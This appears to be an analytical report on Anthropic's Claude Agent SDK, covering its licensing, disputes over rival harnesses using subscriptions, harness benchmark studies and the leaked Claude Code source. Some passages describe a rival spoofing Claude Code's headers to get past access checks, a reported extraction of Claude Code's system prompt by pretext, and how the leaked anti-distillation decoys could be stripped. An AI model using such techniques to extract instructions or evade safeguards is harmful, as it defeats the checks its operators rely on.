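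Claude Code can also call the developer's code. For example, a developer can write a Python function that looks up an order and offer it to the model as a tool. The library presents the function as an MCP server that runs inside the developer's program. Hooks are functions that Claude Code calls at fixed points in its loop. A hook that runs before each shell command could block any command containing `git push` and return a reason. A script could still push code without those words appearing in the command, but the hook runs every time, regardless of the model's output.

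Developers can replace the system prompt, define subagents, and swap the built-in editing tool for their own. But if Claude Code has a bug in how it summarises long conversations, they can't fix it themselves, only report it.

### Writing the loop against the plain API

The alternative is to call the model directly. Anthropic's Client SDK sends text to the API and returns the reply, and the developer writes the loop. Its skeleton is short:

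```python
while True:
    reply = ask_model(conversation, tools)
    conversation.append(reply)
    if not reply.tool_requests:
        break
    for request in reply.tool_requests:
        conversation.append(run_tool(request))
```

Most of the work is in writing `run_tool`, which has to read files, edit them and run commands safely, and in adding what the sketch leaves out. The sketch has no permission checks or turn limit, and it fails once the conversation outgrows the context window. Anthropic offers a tool runner, still in beta, that runs the loop, but the developer has to handle the rest.

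A developer who writes their own harness owns it, can fix any part of it and can connect it to another company's model. The Agent SDK saves most of that work, but the developer gives up control over the parts Anthropic supplies.

### One package, two kinds of licence

The Python package combines a small open wrapper with a large closed program. The TypeScript package has no open wrapper.

| Part | Terms | Source published? |
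|---|---|---|
| Python wrapper | MIT, according to the package's licence label | Yes |
| TypeScript package | Anthropic's Commercial Terms | Apparently not |
| Claude Code program bundled with either | Anthropic's Commercial Terms | No |

In the Python readme, Anthropic applies its Commercial Terms to use of the SDK, except where a component's own licence file sets different terms. The repository has had a licence file since June 2025. The file history in Anthropic's *Claude Agent SDK for Python* (2025) shows that the company added the section on commercial terms on December 9, 2025, the day it donated MCP. The natural reading is that the MIT licence covers only the wrapper. However, the whole package is labelled "OSI Approved :: MIT License", so an automatic licence check that reads only the label would record the bundled program as open source too.

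On the Python registry PyPI, Anthropic listed a 241 kB source archive for version 0.1.70, from April 2026, while the ready-to-install packages containing Claude Code ranged from about 64 to 78 MB. The open part is thus less than half of one percent of what a developer installs. (Much of the rest is probably the JavaScript engine packed in with the program, so the figure overstates how much of Anthropic's own code is closed.)

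According to its readme, Anthropic's *Claude Agent SDK* for TypeScript is covered by the Commercial Terms, with the same exception for components that have their own licence. The package index Libraries.io lists the licence as "Aladdin", but the readme doesn't mention it and the label is probably a mistake. According to Ecosyste.ms, the public TypeScript repository holds 142 KB, mainly shell scripts, so it can't contain much of the library.

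A rival could adapt the MIT-licensed Python wrapper to start its own agent, but it would gain little, because the wrapper mostly carries messages to and from the agent, which performs the tasks.

### Terms for products built on the SDK

The Commercial Terms explicitly cover products that a developer offers to its own customers. For example, a company can build a travel assistant on the SDK, pay Anthropic for the model through an API key, and sell the assistant to people who have no Anthropic account.

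The ban on building competing products also applies, which is awkward for a library meant for building agents. Anthropic's migration guide suggests using the SDK for code-review agents and security reviewers, but Anthropic also sells a product called Claude Security. Read literally, the ban could cover a developer who took the suggestion. Anthropic is unlikely to enforce it against a developer for following its own advice, but the clause doesn't prevent it from doing so.

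Anthropic has enforced the ban against large rivals. VentureBeat reports that it cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API in August 2025, after OpenAI had used Claude to benchmark its own models. In January 2026 xAI staff lost access to Claude in the code editor Cursor. An xAI co-founder told them that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was applying the policy to all its major competitors. Both cases involved the model rather than the SDK, but the same terms cover the SDK. The 2024 version of the terms let Anthropic suspend a customer it reasonably believed was breaking the restrictions, and required only "reasonable efforts" to give written notice.

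The branding rules distinguish products built with the SDK from Anthropic's own. A developer may call an agent "Claude Agent", or write that a product with its own name is "Powered by Claude", but may not use the name "Claude Code" or imitate Claude Code's text artwork. This is a little odd, because the product does run Claude Code, and hosting companies may say so.

The ban on modifying the program comes from the rules in Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* for companies that host Claude Code. They cover anyone "preinstalling or running Claude Code" in a product, which taken literally includes every product built on the SDK. But they also forbid a company from paying for its users' Claude usage, while Anthropic tells SDK developers to use their own API keys. The two sets of rules are consistent only if the hosting rules apply to products that offer users Claude Code itself, and the SDK's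 terms apply to products that use it as a component. In either case, developers have no right to modify the program, because the Commercial Terms forbid reverse engineering and the MIT licence doesn't cover it.

They may pass on unmodified copies, though. Anthropic's TypeScript readme includes instructions for bundling the Claude Code binary into a single-file application. Anthropic collects usage data through the SDK, including whether people accept or reject generated code, along with associated conversation data. It says it has policies against training models on this feedback, but a company whose product overlaps with Anthropic's would still be giving a competitor a fairly detailed view of how people use that product.

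### Subscription logins and rival harnesses

In 2026, most of the conflict over outside harnesses concerned the price of access to Claude. Anthropic charges API users by the token and subscribers a flat fee, up to $200 a month for the Max plan. One Hacker News user quoted by VentureBeat estimated that a month of heavy Claude Code use could cost more than $1,000 at API prices. The price difference gave people a strong reason to connect other harnesses to their subscriptions.

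OpenCode did so through OAuth, which lets a program act for a user's account without seeing the password. It sent Anthropic's servers the same identifying headers as Claude Code, so its requests appeared to come from the official program. When Anthropic blocked this on January 9, Shihipar said the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness." Some users also lost their accounts because the new filters mistook them for abusers, and Anthropic began restoring those accounts. OpenCode responded with its own $200 plan, which reportedly reached Claude through a business API gateway. It also said it would work with OpenAI to let people use their Codex subscriptions in OpenCode.

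In February, Anthropic caused more confusion about the rule by updating its documentation to forbid people from using the login tokens of individual Claude accounts in other companies' software. After an outcry, it said that nothing was changing, as Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* recounts. This was partly true, because Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms already restricted access without an API key unless the company had explicitly permitted it. But Anthropic had now named the practice and started to block it.

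Anthropic sent legal demands to OpenCode on March 19, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Sends Lawyers to OpenCode, Killing Claude Max Plugin* quotes OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, who wrote that his team had tried to persuade Anthropic to support developer choice, "but they sent lawyers." OpenCode complied, and no lawsuit was reported. Its code change, summarised in FeedBagel's *GitHub Pull Request*, was titled "Remove anthropic references per legal requests". It deleted the login plugin at the centre of the dispute, a prompt file, and the hints that pointed users to Anthropic as a provider.

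At noon Pacific time on April 4, Anthropic extended the block to tools such as the agent OpenClaw (Roboin, 2026). Subscribers who wanted to keep using these tools had to buy extra usage or switch to an API key. Boris Cherny said the subscriptions had not been designed for the way the tools use Claude. Anthropic offered affected subscribers a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026).

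In May, Anthropic proposed a compromise. From June 15, outside tools would work with paid plans again, but they would draw on a separate monthly credit, as would the Agent SDK and `claude -p`, the command that runs Claude Code from a script. The credit ranged from $20 to $200 depending on the plan, and Anthropic would charge usage against it at full API rates, according to The Decoder. Someone on a $200 plan whose scripts used $1,000 worth of tokens would have had to pay another $800. The change also affected tools that ran Anthropic's own harness, such as Zed's code editor. Zed (2026) told its users that running Claude Code inside the editor would no longer count against their ordinary limits. Subscribers reacted angrily, and some said they were switching to Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

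The separate credit never took effect. On June 15, the day it was due to start, Anthropic announced in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) that it had paused the change and that the SDK, `claude -p` and third-party apps still drew on subscription limits. On October 7 it added monthly API credits to the Max, Ultra and Team plans, for use with an API key, in addition to their subscription limits.

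The June notice is hard to square with April, when Anthropic had told subscribers that outside tools would need separate payment. The most likely explanation is that "third-party apps" means software that drives Anthropic's own harness, as Zed does, while a harness that sends its own requests with a subscriber's login remains forbidden. The rules published by late 2026 fit that reading:

| Situation | May it use a Claude subscription? |
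|---|---|
| A subscriber runs their own script on the Agent SDK | Yes, within the plan's limits |
| A hosting company installs unmodified Claude Code, and each customer signs in | Yes |
| A company offers Claude login in its own SDK-based product | No, unless Anthropic has approved it |
| A rival harness sends requests with a subscriber's login | No |

In the last two cases an API key is still an option, so Anthropic has made rival harnesses more expensive to use with Claude but has not blocked them. Subscribers who want the flat price have to use Anthropic's harness.

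### Claude Managed Agents

With the Agent SDK, developers run the agent themselves. Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, runs it in Anthropic's cloud, and developers define the task, tools and limits through an API. The Decoder reported that the service cost $0.08 per session hour at launch, on top of the model's usual token prices. At that rate, an agent running continuously for 30 days would cost $57.60 before token charges.

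Anthropic claims in *Claude Managed Agents* that the service gets a product finished ten times faster, partly because developers no longer have to rework their loops for every new model. *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example of that rework. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic added context resets to its harness. Anthropic says the resets became outdated with Claude Opus 4.5. Developers who had built their own loops would have had to notice this and remove the workaround.

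The service separates the harness, which calls Claude, from the sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's code runs. When the agent posts to Slack through an MCP tool, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the password or key to the request. Code running in the sandbox never has the credential, so a malicious file that takes over the agent can't steal it from there.

Since launch, Anthropic has let customers run more of the service themselves. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced in May that customers could host the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* describes a private beta, opened on November 12, in which they can also host the harness. The customer operates the server, its database and the machines where tools run, and keeps the session history and credentials. Claude still runs outside the customer's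 environment, and the server sends requests for Claude to Anthropic, to a cloud provider that offers Claude, or to the customer's own gateway.

This considerably changes who controls the data, but Anthropic still controls the software. Customers need to ask Anthropic for access, and Help Net Security reports no release of source code. Because the service is in beta, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit the company's liability to $1,000 or the customer's fees over the previous twelve months, whichever is lower. A bank that ran such an agent on its internal systems would carry nearly all of the risk.

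### What outsiders gain and what ties it to Claude

Measured against the four permissions, these products mostly grant the second:

| Product | Read | Run | Change and redistribute | Help govern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python wrapper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can contribute; Anthropic decides |
| Claude Code inside the SDK | No | Yes, on Anthropic's terms | Unmodified copies only, inside a product | No |
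| Managed Agents, hosted by Anthropic | No | As a paid service | No | No |
| Managed Agents, self-hosted | No source release reported | By request | No such right announced | No |

Permission to run the SDK is still valuable, because a small company with no experience of building agents can install it and have an agent that edits files, runs commands, delegates to subagents and summarises its own history. Any resulting capability spillover goes to companies that build products on Claude. Developers of rival models get very little, because the terms forbid using the SDK to compete and the harness is made to call Claude.

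The Information reported that some developers already run Claude Code with other companies' models. A self-hosted server that sends its requests to the customer's gateway might allow something similar. Trilogy AI's *The Plumbing Wars* called the Claude-only harness the catch in Managed Agents as first launched.

In June 2025 Anthropic cut nearly all the direct Claude 3.x capacity of Windsurf, a coding tool that relied on Claude, with less than a week's notice, according to VentureBeat. Windsurf had to withdraw direct access from free users, ask people to bring their own API keys, and promote Google's Gemini instead. It still had its own product, but a company that had built on the Agent SDK would lose the model and, unless it found another that worked with Claude Code, the use of the harness too. A company that had built on OpenAI's Codex SDK could keep a copy of the harness, because its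 licence allows that, and connect it to a different model.

If the company moved off the Agent SDK, most of its skills and custom tools should transfer with little work, because other agents can load the skills and the tools already follow MCP. It would have to rewrite its hooks and permission settings for the new harness.

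## How much of an agent's capability lies in the harness

Anthropic's terms keep rival developers from building on Claude Code's harness, but how much the rivals lose depends on how much the harness adds to the model. The most direct way to measure this is to run the same model on the same tasks in several harnesses. Researchers did this repeatedly in 2026, and most found that good harnesses differ a lot in how many tokens they use but only a little in how many tasks they complete.

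### Seventeen passes against twenty-two

A widely quoted figure suggests a bigger effect. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026), an audit of 246 open-source repositories for the software company Marmelab, opens with a test in which one model's success rate ranged from 68% to 88% across eight harnesses. Zaninotto calls this about the only thing that anyone has properly measured.

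The test came from Composio, a company that connects agents to other software. For *8 Best AI Agent Harnesses in 2026*, Dash (2026) ran the model Kimi K3 in each of the eight harnesses on 25 tasks in business applications such as Gmail, Slack and Google Sheets. One task was to find ten eligible invoices and add them to a ledger, leaving out the expired ones. Automated checks inspected the applications themselves, so an agent couldn't pass by claiming to have finished. Oh My Pi passed 22 tasks, Claude Code passed 19, and Codex came last with 17.

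All eight harnesses passed 12 of the tasks and none passed three others, so their scores differ only on the remaining ten. Oh My Pi must have passed all ten, and Codex five. If the two were equally good, each of the five tasks that separate them would be a coin toss, and the chance of all five going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. That figure would be suggestive only if Dash had picked these two harnesses in advance. They are the best and worst of eight, picked out after the results came in, so a gap this large between them is more likely to arise by chance.

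A fairer comparison is with the gap that luck alone would produce among eight equally good harnesses. Shuffling the passes on each task at random among the eight gives an average gap of about four tasks between the highest and lowest totals, and Dash observed a gap of five. By Cochran's Q, a standard test for comparing several methods on the same tasks, equally good harnesses would produce a spread at least this uneven about one time in six.

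Dash also counted only one attempt per task and harness, so the results don't show how much each harness varies between attempts. Composio's *Finding the Best Harness for DeepSeek V4 Flash* repeated the test with another model and 30 harder workflows, and the order changed. Pi, which had tied for fifth, came first with 20 passes, according to *Pi agent is just better*. Oh My Pi had 17, and Codex rose from last place to a tie with Claude Code at 16. Neither test involved much programming, although Zaninotto had limited the audit to harnesses for software development.

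### Swapping the harness or just running it again

Several groups had measured harnesses more carefully by the time Zaninotto's article appeared, and the best study came shortly afterwards. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then repeated the same runs. The repeat shows how much of a difference between two harnesses is due to the model's randomness.

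Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from software projects. An agent succeeds if its fix passes the project's tests. This table gives results for five of the models on the 45 hardest tasks. Each number comes from a single run.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
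| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

Scores differ far more down any column than across a row. Liu and Han also counted the tasks that passed in one run and failed in another. The median was 13% of tasks between two runs of the same harness, 13% between two harnesses, and 26% between two models.

With only 45 tasks, the test would detect a 13-point advantage for one harness only about half the time, so Liu and Han ran four of the models on the other 447 usable tasks. Averaged over those models, Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is striking because mini-SWE-agent gives the model only the command line as a tool and does nothing to manage the context window. *Harness Engineering* puts mini-SWE-agent at roughly 100 lines, against around 500,000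 for Claude Code.

Claude Code might do better with the model it was designed for. With Claude Opus 5.5, it led each of the other two harnesses by about two points on the larger set, with intervals from zero to four points. Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 in a release of Claude Code a year older than the current one, and the model's scores in the two versions were within one task of each other on the 45 hard tasks. A test that small could miss a gain of several points from a year of engineering, but probably not a gain of twenty.

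METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, also found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over the harnesses it compared them with (METR, February 2026). The measure was time horizon, roughly the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct, a very simple loop, in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, which are recalculations on randomly redrawn results, so the two were about equal. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own harness in only 14.5% of samples. Raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million, in case it needed more, barely changed the result.

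Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, held the model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, on 50 tasks. Later releases did not solve statistically significantly more tasks, but they used nearly twice as many tokens. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three open harnesses and found gaps of zero to eight percentage points in the share of tasks solved. The harness that used the fewest tokens per solved task used about one-fortieth as many as the one that used the most. The research institute imec found that three coding harnesses solved between 44% and 53% of their tasks, a similarly narrow range.

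### When the harness changes the result

Some experiments do find large effects, and they tend to involve either a shortage of space or a poor fit between harness and model.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran the same model in two versions of a harness. The context window was only 20,480 tokens, about a tenth of the 200,000-token window in the earlier skills example. One version kept the whole conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. The second version solved 72 of 169 tasks and the first solved 43, a gain of 17 percentage points from changing only the harness.

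*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 176 combinations of model, task set, context window size and harness parts, using a harness whose parts could be switched on and off. Managing the context helped most in small windows, mainly because it kept the agent from running out of space before it finished. A planning tool helped weaker models solve more tasks, but for stronger models it mostly saved money. Ready-made tools for reading and editing files helped models that were poor at using the command line, and the others did well without them. If this pattern holds, better models will need the harness less for accuracy and more for keeping costs down.

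How well a harness suits the model can also matter. When Liu and Han ran OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, it trailed the other two harnesses by eight to nine points. The likely cause is that OpenCode stopped when a response hit the length limit, whereas Claude Code asked the model to continue. This ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, though, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. *Pairing Matters* (2026), which tested six harnesses with each of three models, also found that results depended on the combination.

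The largest reported advantage for Claude Code comes from HAL, a leaderboard run at Princeton. Its CORE-Bench Hard test has 45 tasks that ask an agent to reproduce scientific results from the original code. *Harness Effect* (2026) compares Claude Code with Princeton's CORE-Agent on this test. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 13 tasks with CORE-Agent and 21 with Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17 to 28, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 16 tasks. These gaps are too big and too consistent to be luck, but they don't show whether Claude Code was unusually good or CORE-Agent unusually poor. METR found no such advantage for Claude Code over a plain loop with Claude Opus 4.5, so CORE-Agent may have been limiting the newer models. Liu and Han cite an extreme case of this kind of problem, in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full one.

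This probably also explains why surveys of many harnesses report such wide spreads. Greyling's *Agent = Model + Harness* describes a benchmark with 106 tasks and eight models where the best of six harnesses scored 76.2 and the worst, OpenClaw, scored 52.4. OpenClaw is mainly a personal assistant for messaging apps and passes its coding jobs to other agents. *How good is your harness?* analysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a leaderboard of command-line tasks, and concluded that choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model. Such spreads depend heavily on how bad the worst entry is. For a rival developer deciding whether it needs Claude Code, the relevant comparison is with the best open alternative, and that gap is small.

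Claude Code is often expensive to run with other companies' models. Its system prompt and tool definitions take up 16,600 tokens, which it sends again at every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. In Liu and Han's runs with GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the three harnesses cost nearly the same.

These benchmarks leave out much of what people pay for, because no user interrupts the agent, refuses a command or comes back the next day to continue. *Harness Engineering* found that most of the code in commercial harnesses deals with safety, convenience and extensions rather than with completing the task. A rival without that code would have a worse product, but not necessarily a less capable agent.

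### Claude Code's decline in March and April 2026

In early 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced the complaints to three changes in the harness and the products built on it. The changes did not affect the API, so developers who called the same models directly did not have the problem.

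| What Anthropic changed | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Effect, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests, much shorter waits |
| Cleared old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 | April 10 | Forgetfulness and repetition; no figure |
| Told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in its final reply | April 16 | April 20 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

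The second change had a bug. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but Claude Code cleared it on every later turn, so the model kept working without any record of why it had made its earlier choices. The repeated clearing also interfered with the caching that makes long conversations cheaper, and Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their usage limits early.

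This is close to a natural experiment, because the harness changed while the model stayed the same, and people noticed. But it is a poor measure of the size of the effect, because the changes overlapped and reached different users at different times, and the last one arrived on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's only figure is the 3% drop, which it found by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and testing on a broader set of evaluations than before. The most ordinary of the three changes, the lower reasoning effort, isn't really a matter of harness design, because it is a setting for how long the model thinks that any API user can choose.

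Outside measurements are bigger but harder to interpret. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude had moved from studying the code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These findings fit the first two changes well. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the head of the security company TrustedSec, who said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but the article gives no method, so the number is hard to use. It also cites the security company Veracode, which found that Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, against 51% and 50% for two older Claude models. Those figures are nearly identical and compare models, so they aren't evidence of a decline in the harness.

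Anthropic's own tests had missed the problem for weeks because its staff used different builds from its customers, the test suite was too narrow, and the reasoning bug appeared only in sessions left idle. The published benchmarks would miss such a bug too, since no benchmark run stops for an hour and then resumes. The controlled studies may therefore understate what the harness contributes to ordinary work over several days. Still, the episode mostly shows that a faulty harness can waste a model's ability, and showing that an excellent harness adds to it is much harder.

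### What the leaked code contained

The source code that Anthropic exposed on March 31, version 2.1.88, dates from the middle of this decline. It came out five days after the faulty change to old reasoning and ten days before the fix, so the leaked files and any faithful rebuild of Claude Code from them probably included the bug.

*Harness Engineering* compares Claude Code, using a circulated copy of its leaked source, with ten other harnesses, and much of what it describes concerns saving space and money. Claude Code has 43 tools but holds back many of their descriptions until the model searches for them, which shortens the opening prompt by about 40%. It summarises the conversation when fewer than about 13,000 tokens of space remain, then reloads files the model was using. It runs read-only tools, such as file searches, at the same time and edits one after another. It finds code by ordinary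 keyword search, as do nearly all the other harnesses in the study.

A subagent can start from a copy of the main agent's conversation. Because the copy begins with exactly the same text, the API can reuse its cached work, which makes the subagent much cheaper than a fresh one. The leaked code also had a coordinator mode, in which one agent assigns work to others. The rules for this are mostly written in a prompt rather than in program code. For example, the coordinator must understand a helper's findings before giving it more work, and must not approve weak results.

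Some of the comments were more revealing than the code. According to one, in 1,279 sessions the automatic summary had failed at least 50 times in a row, wasting about 250,000 API calls a day across all users. The fix was to stop trying after three failures. A competitor that ran into the same problem could have solved it in an afternoon, but it could learn from the comment where to look.

The unreleased features included KAIROS, the always-on mode mentioned earlier. Its code referred to daily logs, subscriptions to GitHub events, a refresh every five minutes, and a nightly job that condensed the agent's memories. *SDAD* (2026), a paper on software development with agents, calls the nightly job Auto Dream. The code was incomplete and switched off for the public, so it shows that Anthropic was considering these features, not that they worked.

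The leak also exposed defences against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another in order to copy its abilities. With one of them turned on, Claude Code asked Anthropic's server to add definitions of tools that don't exist to the model's prompt. Anyone who recorded Claude Code's traffic to train a competing model would then have training data contaminated by the decoys. Four conditions had to hold at once:

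- Anthropic had built the feature into that copy of the program.
- The user was running Claude Code from the terminal, not through the SDK.
- The requests went to Anthropic's own API and not through another provider.
- Anthropic had switched the feature on remotely.

The defence was easy to avoid by deleting the instruction from each request before it left the machine. A second mechanism replaced the text between tool calls with a summary, but only for Anthropic's own staff. Both were meant to protect the model's behaviour, which the leak did not expose, and neither protected the harness.

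Another piece of code attached a computed value to each request so that Anthropic's servers could check that the request came from the real Claude Code. Anthropic had sent OpenCode legal demands earlier in March, and this check also gave it a technical way to detect rival harnesses posing as Claude Code to use Anthropic's subscriptions.

### What was public before the leak

Much of the design was available already, some of it from Anthropic. Between December 2024 and September 2025 the company published four articles on building agents, which *Harness Engineering* summarises:

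| Article | Main advice |
|---|---|
| *Building Effective Agents* | Write a simple loop yourself and avoid general-purpose agent frameworks |
| *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* | Let a lead agent give separate parts of a research task to helpers |
| *Writing Effective Tools for AI Agents* | Offer a few well-chosen tools and test their descriptions |
| *Effective Context Engineering for AI Agents* | Fetch information when the agent needs it, summarise long conversations and keep notes outside the window |

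The articles contain substantive findings, including unfavorable ones. Anthropic reported that its multi-agent research system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation but used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. It also warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel than research tasks do.

Harnesses outside Anthropic are much like the ones the articles recommend. None of the eleven harnesses in *Harness Engineering* runs on a general-purpose agent framework, and most let a main agent delegate to helpers. The study does not establish whether other companies followed Anthropic's advice or reached the same conclusions independently. Either way, a developer in early 2026 could learn the general design from the articles.

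Outsiders could also get the more specific parts. In January 2026, two months before the leak, *Just Ask* (2026) reported getting Claude Code's system prompt by asking for it. The researchers told Claude Code they wanted to compare its prompt with those of its subagents, and it disclosed its own and then extracted the others. The prompts showed, among other things, that the subagent for exploring code may not change files. The prompts were also in the readable program that Anthropic shipped until April.

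So the leak mainly added what a prompt or an article leaves out, such as exact thresholds, engineers' comments, records of past failures, and plans.

### What rivals gained

Other harnesses became more like Claude Code in the months after the leak. *Harness Engineering* compared the source code of eight systems in April and July 2026, so the changes it found can be roughly dated. But most of what the rivals adopted was visible without the leaked files.

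| Change between April and July 2026 | Could a rival have learned it elsewhere? |
|---|---|
| Codex adopted Claude Code's names for hook events, word for word | Yes, because users need the names to write hooks |
| OpenHands adopted Claude Code's plugin format | Yes, because plugin authors write in it |
| Codex added a model that reviews risky actions | Yes, since Anthropic describes its own version to users |
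| Tools that load only when needed went from one system to three | Yes, since Anthropic offers a similar tool search through its API |
| OpenHands copied the boundary between the fixed and changing parts of the prompt | Probably, but the leaked code made it easier to see |

The change in the last row is the most likely to have come from the leak, because it saves money by keeping the unchanging part of a prompt in the cache, which users of Claude Code never see. But the comparison shows only what changed in the code, not where the engineers got the idea. Comments in Hermes, an open-source agent by Nous Research, credit particular features to OpenCode, Codex, OpenClaw and Goose, which all have public code. A comment crediting stolen or leaked files would be surprising, so the absence of one proves little.

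claw-code has the clearest connection to the leak, since Sigrid Jin built it from the exposed source, but neither Liu and Han, Dash, nor Vats and Golev tested it. Someone would have to run one model in claw-code and in an older open harness on the same tasks, several times, to find out whether the leaked design made any difference.

The evidence on Chinese coding agents is better, though indirect. Their makers released both new models and new harnesses during 2026, so a better score after March could come from either. Liu and Han separated the two effects by running Chinese models inside Claude Code. A harness copied from leaked files would be unlikely to help these models more than Claude Code did, which was very little. On the larger task set, with two Qwen models, Claude Code scored 1.4 and 1.8 points below mini-SWE-agent, and given the intervals, it could be ahead by about one point at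 most. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it led by 1.6 points, and could be ahead by about three at most.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek's own command-line harness passed 21 of the 45 hard tasks, while the other three harnesses passed between 19 and 23. Whatever DeepSeek may have learned from the leak, its harness did no better on this test than an open one of about 100 lines. Qwen Code also showed no significant improvement across the 35 releases studied, although that study wasn't designed to detect an effect of the leak, and only the releases after March are relevant to it.

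Rivals could also freely copy the code of Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, although Google stopped offering Gemini CLI to consumers in June 2026 and moved them to Antigravity CLI, whose source it has not published. Developers can also automate the work of improving a harness. *Harness Engineering* describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which software repeatedly revised a harness that began with only the command line, until it solved 71.9% of SWE-bench Verified. Better tools and a long-term memory brought most of the gain, while the new system prompt on its own made the results worse. Copying Claude Code's system prompt, which attracted much of the early interest in its internals, was therefore unlikely to make another agent more capable.

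The argument from Liu and Han's results has two gaps. Their tasks are single repairs that an agent finishes alone, so the results could miss a gain on work that lasts for days, where memory and recovery from errors matter more. Liu and Han also measure only the finished harness, not the effect of knowing a competitor's plans. A company that read about KAIROS in April could have started on its own always-on agent sooner, and that gain from the leak would appear in its release date, not in a benchmark score.

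## Explanations of the mixed pattern of release

The Claude Code leak was unintended, but Anthropic chose the rest of the pattern. It opened MCP and Agent Skills, kept the harness closed, sent takedown notices against copies, and let paying developers run the harness through the Claude Agent SDK. Worry about spreading agent capability might explain some of these choices, but a company without that worry might have made all of them. Anthropic's own statements do little to explain the choices, because they are mostly about models.

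### What Anthropic has said about spreading capabilities

Anthropic's clearest statement about what it releases is *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), which divides the company's research into three kinds. Capabilities research tries to make AI systems better at tasks of any sort. Alignment capabilities research looks for ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and alignment science tests how well those methods work. Anthropic said it generally does not publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." It also said it had used its first Claude model, trained in spring 2022, for safety research instead of releasing it, and had begun to deploy Claude once the gap to the best public models was smaller.

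Anthropic still had this passage on its website in July 2026. The document doesn't mention agent tools or protocols, but Anthropic wrote it 20 months before launching MCP and almost two years before releasing Claude Code.

It isn't clear whether the policy covers a harness. Anthropic's definition of capabilities research includes work that makes language models more efficient, and a better way of summarising long conversations would seem to qualify. But the policy is about publishing research, and the word "generally" allows exceptions. Anthropic described in its engineering articles how it had built its multi-agent research system, which suggests that it reads the policy narrowly. Either Anthropic doesn't count this as capabilities research, or it relaxed the policy without changing the text.

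Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to the cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on October 26, 2026. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This structure lets the directors give up some profit to slow the spread of a dangerous capability but doesn't oblige them to.

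Press accounts quote or summarise more specific statements from the filing:

- Anthropic's safety work "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept fewer limits, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.
- Anthropic uses guardrails and trusted access programmes to block misuse of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.
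- It delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.
- Its strategy "prioritizes model capability as a principal source of differentiation," in a passage that reached the developer Lasn, in *Anthropic Has No Moat*, through another commentator.

All four statements concern the model, and none covers agent tools.

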